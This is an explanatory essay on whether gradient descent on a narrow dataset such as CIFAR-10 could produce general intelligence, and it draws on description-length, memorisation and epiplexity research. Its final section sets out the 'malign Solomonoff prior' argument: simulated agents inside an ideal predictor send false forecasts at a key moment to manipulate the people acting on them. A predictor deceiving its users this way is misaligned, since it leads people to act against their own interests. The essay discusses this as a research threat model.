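# Can gradient descent on a narrow dataset lead to general intelligence, and when does memorisation win?

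## What is being asked, and what does gradient descent reward?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out random, and an algorithm changes them little by little until the network gives good answers on a collection of examples. For nearly all modern systems, that algorithm is some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the network's error on a small batch of examples. SGD has produced image classifiers, superhuman chess engines, and language models that can attempt almost any task described in words. Those language models learned from trillions of words on every subject. It is much less clear what SGD would produce from a small or monotonous collection of examples, if the network were big enough and trained for long enough.

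Suppose a laboratory builds a network so large that some setting of its weights would make it a general intelligence, meaning a system able to learn and solve a wide range of tasks unlike those in its training. The laboratory has unlimited compute, but its only data is CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of tiny labelled pictures. The question is whether training on these pictures would ever move the network towards those weights, or would produce a network that can only label pictures.

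CIFAR-10 is a tiny dataset. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes don't overlap, and pickup trucks, which could fit either vehicle class, are left out of both. Only the 50,000 images in the training set influence the network's weights. Researchers use the other 10,000, the test set, to check how the trained network does on images it wasn't trained on.

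### One training step

An image enters the network as 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue values of its 1,024 pixels. Ten scores come out, one per class. Practitioners call these scores logits, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, works through a case with three classes. Logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog.

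Training minimises cross-entropy instead of the number of mistakes because cross-entropy has a usable slope on every example. A very small change to the weights almost never flips an answer from wrong to right, so the slope of the mistake count is zero nearly everywhere and gives SGD no direction.

The gradient is the list of these slopes. For the logits it has a remarkably short form. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_c, where c is the correct class. The derivative of the first term with respect to z_j is p_j again, and the second term contributes −1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. So:

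gradient of the loss with respect to the logits = p − y

Here y is the label written as ten numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0s elsewhere. The gradient is the prediction minus y.

A CIFAR-10 network that guesses evenly gives the correct class a probability of 0.1. The table follows one image from that point, with the remaining probability assumed to be split equally among the nine wrong classes.

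| Probability on the correct label | Loss | Gradient on the correct logit | Gradient on each wrong logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.1 | +0.011 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 | +0.00011 |

SGD steps against the gradient, so a negative entry raises the corresponding logit. By the time the network assigns 99.9% probability to the right answer, the gradient on the correct logit is 900 times smaller in magnitude than at the start.

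The algorithm multiplies p − y by the sensitivity of each logit to each weight, averages the result over the batch, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The sensitivities can change during training, so the updates don't necessarily shrink in exact proportion to p − y, but an image whose p − y is close to zero contributes little to the update.

This calculation uses only the pixels, the label and the current weights. No term measures whether the network could also prove a theorem or learn to prove one. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the 50,000 training images have the same loss, even if one is little more than a lookup table and the other is generally intelligent. Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights, but that doesn't measure performance on other tasks either.

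Even with unlimited compute, the loss never quite reaches zero, so there is always something left to gain, but that gain is very easy to get. As Dive into Deep Learning points out, cross-entropy keeps falling after the classification is already correct, and a classifier that gets every training example right can lower its loss further by scaling up all its logits by the same factor. In the ten-class case above, doubling the logits takes the probability on the wrong classes from one in a thousand to about one in nine million. This cuts the loss by a factor of several thousand, although no answer changes and the network has learned nothing new about frogs or anything else.

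The blog post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* illustrates the same gap with chess. A model trained to predict the next move in every recorded game, including amateur games, will learn to play both well and badly, because predicting a weak player's blunder lowers the loss just as predicting a grandmaster's best move does. The example shows that the loss rewards whatever predicts the data. It doesn't support the post's much broader conclusion that training of this kind can never lead to superintelligence, because predicting varied enough data might itself require general abilities.

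### Memorising, generalising, and general intelligence

What kinds of network could end up with a low training loss on CIFAR-10?

One possibility is that the network memorises facts particular to each training example (this arrangement of pixels is a frog, that one is a ship), which don't help it classify new pictures. Large networks have enough capacity to do this, and can fit the training set even after researchers replace its labels with random ones. A pure memoriser would have a training loss near zero but would get only about one test image in ten right, the same as guessing on a test set with 1,000 images in each of ten classes.

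Another is in-distribution generalisation, which means performing well on new examples from the same source as the training data. Krizhevsky gives early baseline results for a convolutional network, a design suited to images. It mislabelled 18% of the test images, or 11% when it also trained on altered copies of the training images. Both results are far better than guessing, so the network has learned something about frogs, for example, that holds for frogs it never trained on. It may also have memorised some unusual training images, since a network can do both.

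General intelligence would be a third outcome, much further from the second than the second is from the first. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) places systems on a spectrum of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new points from a known distribution, such as telling unseen cats from unseen dogs. A perfect CIFAR-10 classifier would be at this end of the spectrum. Broad generalisation covers a whole domain of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. A domestic robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would qualify. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before.

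Chollet also explains why people tend to misjudge this. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have used a general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a machine that acquired the same skill some other way. He argues that high skill at a single task is evidence of intelligence only if the task itself is to acquire a broad range of new skills.

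In the thought experiment, the test set can distinguish a memoriser from a network that generalises to new pictures, but it can't distinguish that network from a general intelligence. Both would score well, and a network with ten outputs can't show any other ability. Testing for general intelligence would require connecting the network to new inputs and outputs and measuring how quickly it learned something unrelated to pictures.

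### Small data and narrow data

CIFAR-10 is limited in two ways. It is small, meaning it has few examples, and narrow, meaning every example poses the same kind of task, which is to name the object. A dataset can have either property without the other.

Chess self-play can produce a very large dataset on a narrow subject. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. Its chess training used about 44 million games, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). Each of its 700,000 training steps used 4,096 positions, for a total of nearly 2.9 billion, counting any repeats. Its loss adds a squared error on the predicted result of the game to a cross-entropy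 term on the choice of move, so much of the signal has the same form as CIFAR-10's. The trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess engine. The "general" in the paper's title describes the algorithm, which Silver and colleagues used to train a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go.

Newer chess networks are stronger but just as specialised. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their design added over 100 Elo points, the standard unit of chess strength, to the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, enough for tournament victories over Stockfish. For every position, the network outputs scores for moves from one square to another and a forecast of win, draw or loss.

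A child's worth of language is the opposite case, small and diverse. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, asks entrants to train language models on fewer than 10 million words in one track and fewer than 100 million in another, while current models train on trillions (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) estimates that a child hears roughly 10 million words in the first two to five years and roughly 100 million by age 12. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) lists the larger corpus's sources, which include the British National Corpus, recordings of children and their carers, telephone conversations, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles.

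Predicting the next word is formally a single task, but different words require different knowledge. A model may have to finish a sentence about volcanoes, predict the reply to a question on the telephone, or choose a verb that agrees with a plural subject. Predicting chess moves is narrower, because even an unusual position always requires a chess move. Narrowness is a matter of degree, and the useful measure of it is how many distinct abilities would lower the loss.

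The distinction matters even to the people most optimistic about scale. Gwern's *scaling hypothesis* sets out the view that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences at sufficient scale, which makes diversity part of the claim. The essay also suggests that small models trained on small datasets learn superficial or memorised parts of the data, and that hard, rich problems can force them into true learning. On that view, a bigger network alone would not be enough in the CIFAR-10 experiment, because the problem would still not be rich.

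### Two questions about the path

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo split the problem into two questions. Given a dataset or training environment, an optimiser, and a class of models large enough to include general intelligences, he asked how much better the general intelligences score than the other models, and how straightforward the path to one is.

Both questions can be pictured using a landscape in which each location is one setting of the weights and the altitude is the loss. Ngo's first question is how low general intelligences lie compared with everything else. His second is whether the local slopes usually point towards them, and how deep the hollows along the way are. His easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments general intelligences both score far better than other systems and lie at the end of a favourable path. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments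 are rare. Ngo thought it deserved to be taken seriously, partly because chess and Go had turned out not to require general intelligence.

A "yes" to the first question doesn't imply a "yes" to the second, because SGD never evaluates the whole loss landscape. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, doesn't require a search because an algorithm can compute the best parameters directly, as Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* explains. Deep learning has no such formula, so gradient descent has to search, using only the slope at its current location.

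A general intelligence might need a working memory, a way to plan, and a way to test its own guesses, and these might help with pictures only once they work together. If so, a small change that improves a fragment of the planning machinery doesn't lower the loss on any picture, and the gradient gives it no support. A small change that makes the network respond to blue backgrounds immediately lowers the loss on many ships and airplanes, so SGD makes that change and others like it. Because each step averages over a batch, it can favour features that many images share over facts about a single image. This can help the network generalise in-distribution, but it doesn't help develop abilities that no image requires. Once simple features and memorised exceptions have brought the training images to 0.999, little error remains to drive further change.

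For CIFAR-10, the answer to even the first question is discouraging, because the loss cannot go below zero. If an ordinary classifier or a memoriser already has a loss of 0.001 on each training image, a general intelligence can beat it by at most 0.001 per image. Any larger advantage would be on new images, where a memoriser fails and an ordinary classifier makes some mistakes. But SGD cannot reward that advantage, because test images contribute nothing to the gradient.

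Ngo grants that the hills would not matter with a perfect optimiser, which, given unlimited compute, could in principle examine every setting of the weights and pick whichever scored best. On CIFAR-10, an enormous number of settings would fit the training labels arbitrarily closely, including memorisers and narrow classifiers. No setting would be the best, because scaling up the logits always lowers the loss a little more. Choosing among them would require something other than the training loss, such as a preference for simpler networks.

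## How complex a program can CIFAR-10's labels justify?

We could choose among the many networks that fit the training labels by preferring simpler ones, but only if we can measure simplicity. Description length measures it as the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to correct whatever the model fails to predict. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of a dataset is the one with the smallest total.

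Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, present the idea as a message between two people. Alice has the images and their labels. Bob has only the images, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a program that predicts labels from images, followed by the corrections Bob needs:

total bits = L(program) + Σ −log₂ p(correct label | image)

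The sum on the right is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, summed over all the training images and converted to bits. If the program assigns a probability of one half to the correct label, Alice needs one more bit to encode that label. If it assigns one tenth, she needs 3.32 bits. SGD's training loss includes this sum but not L(program), the length of the program.

A longer program is worth sending only if its extra length is less than the number of label bits it saves.

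### The label budget

Without a program, each of the 50,000 training labels takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits to encode, because the ten classes are equally common. All the labels together take about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. Sending a program longer than that would take more bits than sending the labels directly, even if the program predicted every label correctly.

Suppose an ordinary classifier has length C and assigns a probability of about 93% to each correct label. This leaves 0.1 bit per label unexplained, or 5,000 bits in total. Suppose also that a more general system has a program K bits longer than the classifier's.

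| What Alice sends | Program bits | Unexplained label bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels alone | 0 | 166,000 | 166,000 |
| A lookup table of the labels | 166,000 | 0 | 166,000 |
| An ordinary classifier | C | 5,000 | C + 5,000 |
| A more general system | C + K | 0 at best | C + K at best |

The general system gives a shorter message only if K is less than 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes, which is roughly the length of a hundred words of English. The 0.1 bit per label is an assumption, but the conclusion isn't very sensitive to it. A classifier that left 0.5 bit per label would raise the limit to 25,000 bits, or about three kilobytes. A network that gave every correct training label a probability of 0.999 would leave only about 72 bits in the whole dataset. Some of that improvement might come from memorised labels, though, and those would count towards the length of the program.

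Memorising the labels in a lookup table doesn't shorten the message, because it removes every unexplained bit but adds just as many to the program. Blier and Ollivier prove that nothing can do much better when the labels are random. For 50,000 random labels, the chance that any code saves more than 21 bits is below one in a million. Even a network that fits random labels perfectly can't compress them. A program that shortens the message substantially must therefore capture a real relationship between pictures and labels.

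Real classifiers do shorten the message. In prequential coding, the best method Blier and Ollivier tried, Alice sends the first few labels as they are, and then she and Bob each train the same network on them in exactly the same way, so she never has to send the program. The two identical networks provide the predictions used to send the next block of labels. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels and can train the final network himself. On CIFAR-10 the whole message took 45,300 bits, with a network that reached 93% accuracy on test images. The network needed about 1,000 examples before its predictions beat guessing, and about 5,000 before the running total fell below the number of bits needed to send the labels without a network.

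This result gives a limit that doesn't depend on the assumed 0.1. To beat the prequential code, a general system and its remaining corrections would have to fit into 45,300 bits, or under six kilobytes. The comparison slightly favours the prequential code, because its total excludes the training software that Alice and Bob agree on in advance.

These figures cover only the labels. Bob already has the pictures, which contain far more information. If a learner also had to predict the pixels, the data could justify a much more complex program.

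### How many examples would a longer program need?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the expected total description length as a fixed number of bits for the model plus a number of bits for each example. On a graph of total bits against the number of examples, each candidate program is a straight line. A complex program's line starts higher than a simple program's but climbs more slowly, because the complex program leaves less of each label unexplained.

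The lines cross at the point where the two programs cost the same. If the simple program has length C and leaves r bits per example, and the complex one has length C + K and leaves r − s, then:

C + nr = C + K + n(r − s)

n = K / s

K is the extra length of the complex program, s is the number of bits it saves on each example, and n is the number of examples at which the total savings equal K.

| Extra length K (bits) | Saving per example s (bits) | Examples n | Size relative to CIFAR-10 |
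|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 50,000 | the same |
| 10⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁷ | 200 times |
| 10⁸ | 3.32 | 3 × 10⁷ | 600 times |
| 10⁸ | 0.1 | 10⁹ | 20,000 times |
| 10⁸ | 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 200,000 times |

The row with a saving of 3.32 is the best case for ten balanced classes, in which the general system predicts every label perfectly and the only alternative is guessing. Even then, a program of 10⁸ bits would need 30 million labelled examples to justify it.

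The value of 10⁸ is only illustrative, since nobody knows how long the shortest generally intelligent program is. As a loose comparison, the human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or six billion bits, which is 60 times 10⁸. That probably overstates the instructions for a brain, because much of the genome is repetitive and a lot of it has no known role in building one. But it could also understate what general intelligence requires, because DNA only works inside a living cell and people acquire many of their abilities through years of experience. We therefore can't tell from the genome whether 10⁸ is too high or too low.

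K also depends on where training starts. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network pretrained on varied data already has much of the structure that a complex solution needs, which makes that solution easier to reach. The network in the thought experiment starts with random weights, so it doesn't have this advantage.

Extra compute doesn't increase n. Bob needs each label only once, so a thousand passes over CIFAR-10 still provide only 50,000 labels. More passes may bring the network closer to the best program for those labels, but they don't change which program is best.

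In this formula, a small dataset has a low n, while a narrow one can have an enormous n but a very low s, because a specialised program may already predict nearly everything that is predictable. If general intelligence saved 0.1 bits per position over a specialised chess program, AlphaZero's 2.9 billion chess positions would justify up to 290 million extra bits of program, well above the illustrative K. No number of positions would justify a longer program if the saving were zero.

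### How small a network could hold all the labels?

A network doesn't need to be large to memorise 166,000 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the storage capacity of small GPT-style language models by training them on random sequences of tokens, the units of text such models process. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so if the trained model could be used to describe them in fewer bits, the reduction had to come from memorisation.

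As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. They treat their measurements as lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 46,000 parameters could hold every CIFAR-10 training label. That is a very small network, since connecting the 3,072 pixel values of an image to just 15 neurons takes 46,080 weights.

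The figure comes from language models, and an image classifier might store labels less efficiently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, which would raise the requirement to 83,000 parameters. In a test closer to CIFAR-10, Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small models to learn a random label for each input. It found only about 0.785 bits per parameter, which implies roughly 210,000 parameters. The inputs were sequences of four tokens rather than pictures, so this isn't a direct measurement for image classifiers either.

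The differences hardly matter for an enormous network. With a billion parameters, it could store the labels thousands of times over even at the lowest of these rates, so a lack of capacity would never force it to find a more general solution. But a network with room to memorise won't necessarily memorise first. Song and Ye also found models with ample capacity that learned an arithmetic rule without any delay.

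### Does the argument apply to real training?

An obvious objection is that SGD doesn't minimise description length, so a rule about the shortest message might not predict what it finds.

Marty and colleagues tested whether trained networks nevertheless behave as the rule predicts. Their networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also gave a simple but unreliable clue. In some versions, a small watermark at the edge of the image was highly predictive, but using it required memorising arbitrary patterns. The researchers estimated the description length of a solution based on each clue and calculated the dataset size at which the best solution should change. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes. To find which clue each network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time and measured the drop in accuracy.

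With more data, the networks switched from using colour to using shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, but the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change. The researchers also estimated program length from how much data a network needed to learn each clue, so "simple" here means learnable by a neural network from little data. The results are good evidence for a trade-off between the difficulty of a feature and the data available, but comparing a picture classifier with a general intelligence would go far beyond what these experiments tested.

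The limit on savings doesn't depend on this evidence, because the training loss can't fall below zero. If SGD had no bias towards short programs, it might learn a very long one, but the labels still wouldn't favour a general program.

Real classifiers also seem to be larger than the labels can justify. Blier and Ollivier note that one million weights stored at 32 bits each take up 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the labels. One CIFAR-10 network in their comparison took more than 428 million bits, and another took more than 14 million even after compression. If file size were the right measure of L(program), the argument would rule out ordinary classifiers.

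But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that file size can greatly overstate the information in a network's weights, especially when a large model is trained on little data. The prequential code avoids this problem because Bob reconstructs the weights from the labels and the shared training procedure.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make this more precise in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They take the prequential total and subtract the label bits that the final network leaves unexplained. They prove that, on average, the remainder is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights for a receiver who knows the images and the training procedure. The proof requires that the network fits its labels well and that many different sets of labels could have produced its weights. Strong memorisation violates the second condition, because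 the weights then almost identify the labels. The researchers couldn't check this condition directly, so they tested whether the remainder was related to generalisation, and found a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance across 540 CIFAR-10 networks.

So K has to refer to information, and the number of weights is almost irrelevant. Once the images, training code and random seed are fixed, the labels alone determine the final weights. The labels can therefore add at most 166,000 bits of information to the weights, even if the network has a trillion of them. Anything else that general intelligence requires would have to come from the images, the network's design or the training procedure.

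The value of K is much harder to defend, because a general learning algorithm might be very short. Finzi and colleagues observe that the rules of a game and the AlphaZero algorithm are both simple to describe, yet running them produces large networks with superhuman skill. More generally, an object that looks complex may have a short description if there is enough compute to generate it. For example, a program that tests all possible programs against the data, in order of length, would take very little code. It would be extremely slow, but the thought experiment allows unlimited compute. K could therefore be below 5,000 bits, and the value of 10⁸ doesn't rule this out.

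Even a short program would have to help predict the labels. A trained network performs a fixed number of operations on each image, so it couldn't run an open-ended search, and a version of the program fast enough to fit within that limit might be much longer. The network also receives one image at a time, with no labelled examples. SGD, itself a short learning algorithm, has already learned from the labels and stored the results in the weights. A second learning algorithm inside the network would have no new labels to learn from, so it might not save anything even if K were very small.

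## How much could any learner infer from the images themselves?

Counting only the bits in the labels leaves out most of the dataset. Each image consists of 3,072 one-byte colour values, so the 50,000 training images take up about 154 megabytes, or 1.23 billion bits. That is about 7,400 times the 166,000 bits in the labels.

The classifier's loss depends only on the labels, so we have to change the thought experiment to find out how much of this a learner could use. Suppose the network instead predicts each colour value in a picture from the values before it. Each value has 256 possibilities, so an untrained network that spreads its probability evenly needs 8 bits per value. Every regularity it learns, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, lowers that number.

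### General relativity from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the boldest claim about this kind of inference in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The first message is about 4.2 million bits long, and similar ones follow every ten years. Scientists eventually work out that each message is a frame of video from a universe with different physics, and they infer much of that physics from a handful of frames. CIFAR-10's training images contain about as many raw bits as 290 of these frames.

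Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence", meaning a vastly capable reasoner that updates its probabilities correctly, could watch a falling apple through a webcam and be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. It might still think Newton's theory more likely at that point.

He accepts that data limits inference, since we can't expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it doesn't correlate with. Under this limit, 20 bits could single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses. A webcam frame holds millions of bits, so the number of bits isn't the obstacle to inference.

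The blogger titotal investigated the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The claim is hard to defend. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen 2.2 centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in a billion, so the two theories disagree about the apple's position by less than the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect. A preference for simpler theories would also favour Newton's law, which takes far fewer symbols to write down and less code to simulate. Even if relativity followed from deeper physics the reasoner had already worked out, the evidence for that physics would have to come from the same three frames.

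A weaker version of the claim still holds. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that starts with every computable hypothesis, gives shorter ones more weight, and updates the weights as data arrives. Those hypotheses include relativity, in some computable form, before the first frame, but seeing the apple doesn't make relativity more probable relative to Newtonian gravity. CIFAR-10 would be even harder, because its pictures are unrelated stills with no motion from which to estimate acceleration.

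Another objection is that inference takes time. The scientists in the story have ten years for each frame, and they start with centuries of mathematics. When each step of an argument depends on the previous one, the steps have to be done in order, even with extra processors.

Finzi and colleagues used a cellular automaton to measure how much compute inference can require. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained a network to predict a row of 32 cells four steps ahead, but hid up to five of the starting cells. The compute needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. That fits a strategy of trying every combination, which doubles the work for each extra hidden cell.

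An ordinary network also computes each prediction with a fixed number of layers. Unlimited compute allows more training and wider layers, but the network still can't complete a chain of inference longer than it is deep in a single prediction. The laboratory would have to make the network deeper or run it repeatedly.

### Splitting data into structure and noise

If compute limits what a learner can infer, we need a measure of information that depends on compute. Finzi and colleagues call theirs epiplexity. It starts from the two-part message of the previous section and adds a time limit T. For data X:

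P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], among programs that run within time T

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

|P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data, and E is an average over the datasets the source could have produced. Epiplexity is the length of the best affordable program, so it counts the structure that the learner can use. Time-bounded entropy is the part that still looks like noise to that learner.

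The same data can contain different amounts of structure for different learners. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is a short program that expands a small random seed into a long stream of digits. With unlimited compute, a learner could try every seed and reproduce the stream. Finzi and colleagues prove that to any learner with a realistic time limit, the stream looks almost entirely like noise and has almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as modern cryptography does.

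They also trained networks to predict cellular automata 48 steps ahead under three different rules. One rule produced periodic patterns, which the networks learned almost immediately, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Another produced rows that the networks could not predict at all, with high entropy and no structure to learn. Under the third, rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the process that generates the data is a poor guide to how much a bounded learner can extract from the data.

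### From a loss curve to a limit

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. The simpler of their two methods uses the loss curve, a graph of how badly the network predicts each new piece of data as training goes on. The estimate is the area under the curve and above its final level:

|P| ≈ Σ_i (loss on item i when it first arrives − loss of the final network on item i)

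Suppose the loss falls steadily from 8 bits to 3 over the first 1,000 items and then stays level. The estimate is the area of the triangle between the loss curve and its final level, which is ½ × 5 × 1,000 = 2,500 bits. If the network made the same improvement in ten items, the estimate would be only 25 bits, because the pattern was easy to pick up. If the loss never fell, the estimate would be zero.

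The loss-curve estimate is a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result isn't itself a bound. The stricter method, which takes two to ten times as long, trains a student network on synthetic data from a teacher network and adds up how far their predictions differ at each step. The loss-curve estimates are typically several times larger than the strict ones, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

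The area also has a formula if the loss follows a scaling law, an empirical curve that relates loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

Here E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and N₀, D₀, α and β are constants fitted to each kind of data. As compute grows without limit, the model term goes to zero and the best number of training tokens approaches the size of the dataset, 𝒟. Integrating what remains gives:

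S_∞ = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × 𝒟^(1−β)

Compute no longer appears in the formula. With a fixed dataset, a larger compute budget brings the learner closer to S_∞ but not past it. Only more data raises that limit.

Finzi and colleagues list fitted constants for 32 by 32 images (β = 0.399, D₀ = 1.95 million) and for text (β = 0.285, D₀ = 1.49 billion). The values in the table come from putting these constants into the formula, treating each of CIFAR-10's 154 million colour values as one token, and converting the results to bits.

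| Data | Tokens | Extractable structure (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Images, same size as CIFAR-10 | 154 million | 26 million |
| Text | 154 million | 170 million |
| Images | 1 trillion | 5 billion |
| Text | 1 trillion | 90 billion |

By this estimate, CIFAR-10's images could justify a program of about 26 million bits, or three megabytes. That is more than 150 times the information in all the labels, but only about 2% of the raw pixel data. The rest of the pixel data is redundancy or detail that the learner can't predict.

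The figure is very rough, because the fitted images came from another collection and the constants for 16 by 16 images would give an answer 25 times larger. The comparison with text is also loose, because a text token is a word or part of one, while an image token is a single colour value. Still, in this calculation, 154 million tokens of text, about the size of the larger BabyLM corpus, contain six times as much structure as CIFAR-10. At a trillion tokens, the gap between text and images is a factor of 18, because text has the smaller β and its structure grows faster with dataset size.

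So the limit on a system's length is much looser when the learner uses the pixels as well as the labels. The data could then justify a general system that needed a few million extra bits, provided those bits helped to predict the pictures.

### Why text transfers more widely than pictures

Finzi and colleagues also measured epiplexity directly by training models of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games from Lichess, and greyscale pictures from CIFAR-5M, a much larger collection in the style of CIFAR-10. Text had the most structure. The pictures had the least, although they contained the most information overall, and more than 99% of that information was noise, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. When the team used scaling laws to estimate epiplexity for a trillion tokens of each kind of data, text again ranked highest and raw images ranked low. Converting the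 images into a vocabulary of visual codes before training raised their epiplexity considerably, probably because training could then focus on what the pictures showed.

They use this to explain why models trained on text have been useful for robot control, theorem proving and forecasting, while training on images hasn't brought a similarly broad gain. To predict well, a model has to develop internal procedures, some of which may be reusable on other tasks. It develops more of them when the data has more learnable structure.

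A predictor may even need abilities that nobody used in producing the data. Finzi and colleagues quote an example about murder mysteries from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. An author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a model that predicts the name at the end has to work it out from the clues. The researchers tested a miniature version with random sequences of eight symbols. A table of probabilities determined which symbol followed which, and they hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to use the visible entries and infer the missing ones from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the sequences did no inference. Epiplexity was highest when the model needed both skills.

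This is a reasonable argument that a learner can get more out of data than its source seems to contain, and it could apply to pictures. A network that predicts the lower half of a photograph from the upper half may have to infer what the object is and where the light comes from, but those inferences are about the contents of pictures.

There is little direct evidence that more structure improves transfer. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained chess models on the same games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which is easy to compute from the moves. The other, which had higher epiplexity, gave the final position first, so the model had to infer moves that could have led to it. After further training on two new tasks, both still within chess, models trained on the second format were no better at puzzles but much better at judging which side was ahead. In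 a separate comparison of language models, a method for selecting training data produced both higher epiplexity and better results on other tasks. Neither experiment shows that text is so useful because of the amount of structure in it rather than the variety.

Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure, whatever its content. A network could extract all 26 million bits from CIFAR-10 and learn only about fur, sky and the shapes of wings.

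### With far more compute, the best program might shrink

The limit S_∞ assumes learners that behave like today's neural networks. Finzi and colleagues concede that vastly more compute might reveal much simpler programs for natural data, perhaps ones that simulate the basic laws of physics. They think such programs would take more compute than any physically possible learner could have. But the thought experiment allows unlimited compute, so we can't rule them out on those grounds.

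They found a small case where this happens. Networks had to predict the row that rule 54 produces after 64 steps, either in one jump or in 16 stages of four steps, writing out the row at the end of each stage. With little compute, the single jump worked better, and epiplexity rose as the networks learned more about the moving shapes the rule produces and how they collide. Above a certain compute budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter total message and epiplexity fell sharply. They had probably learned to apply the rule itself, which is short but takes many steps to run.

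For a photograph, the equivalent would be to simulate a universe until it contains the camera and the frog. The program would need the laws of physics and an address that picks out this frog from everything else. The address might be long even if the laws turn out to be short. Some researchers worry about what else an ideal learner would find once it started simulating universes.

### Could an ideal predictor contain agents?

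Solomonoff induction assigns probabilities using the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that this prior takes all programs that print a string and weights each by its description length. In the standard version, each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor discards programs that contradict the data and forecasts using the rest.

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the remaining programs might be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter restate his argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* for a predictor of human actions, but the reasoning applies to other data too. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might realise that another civilisation could be running an ideal predictor and acting on its forecasts. They could then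 broadcast imitations of other worlds' data from a place where a program might read them as its output. Most of these imitations would be wrong, but some would match our data by luck, and the predictor would keep the programs that output them. At an important moment, the inhabitants could send a false prediction that led us to build something that served their interests.

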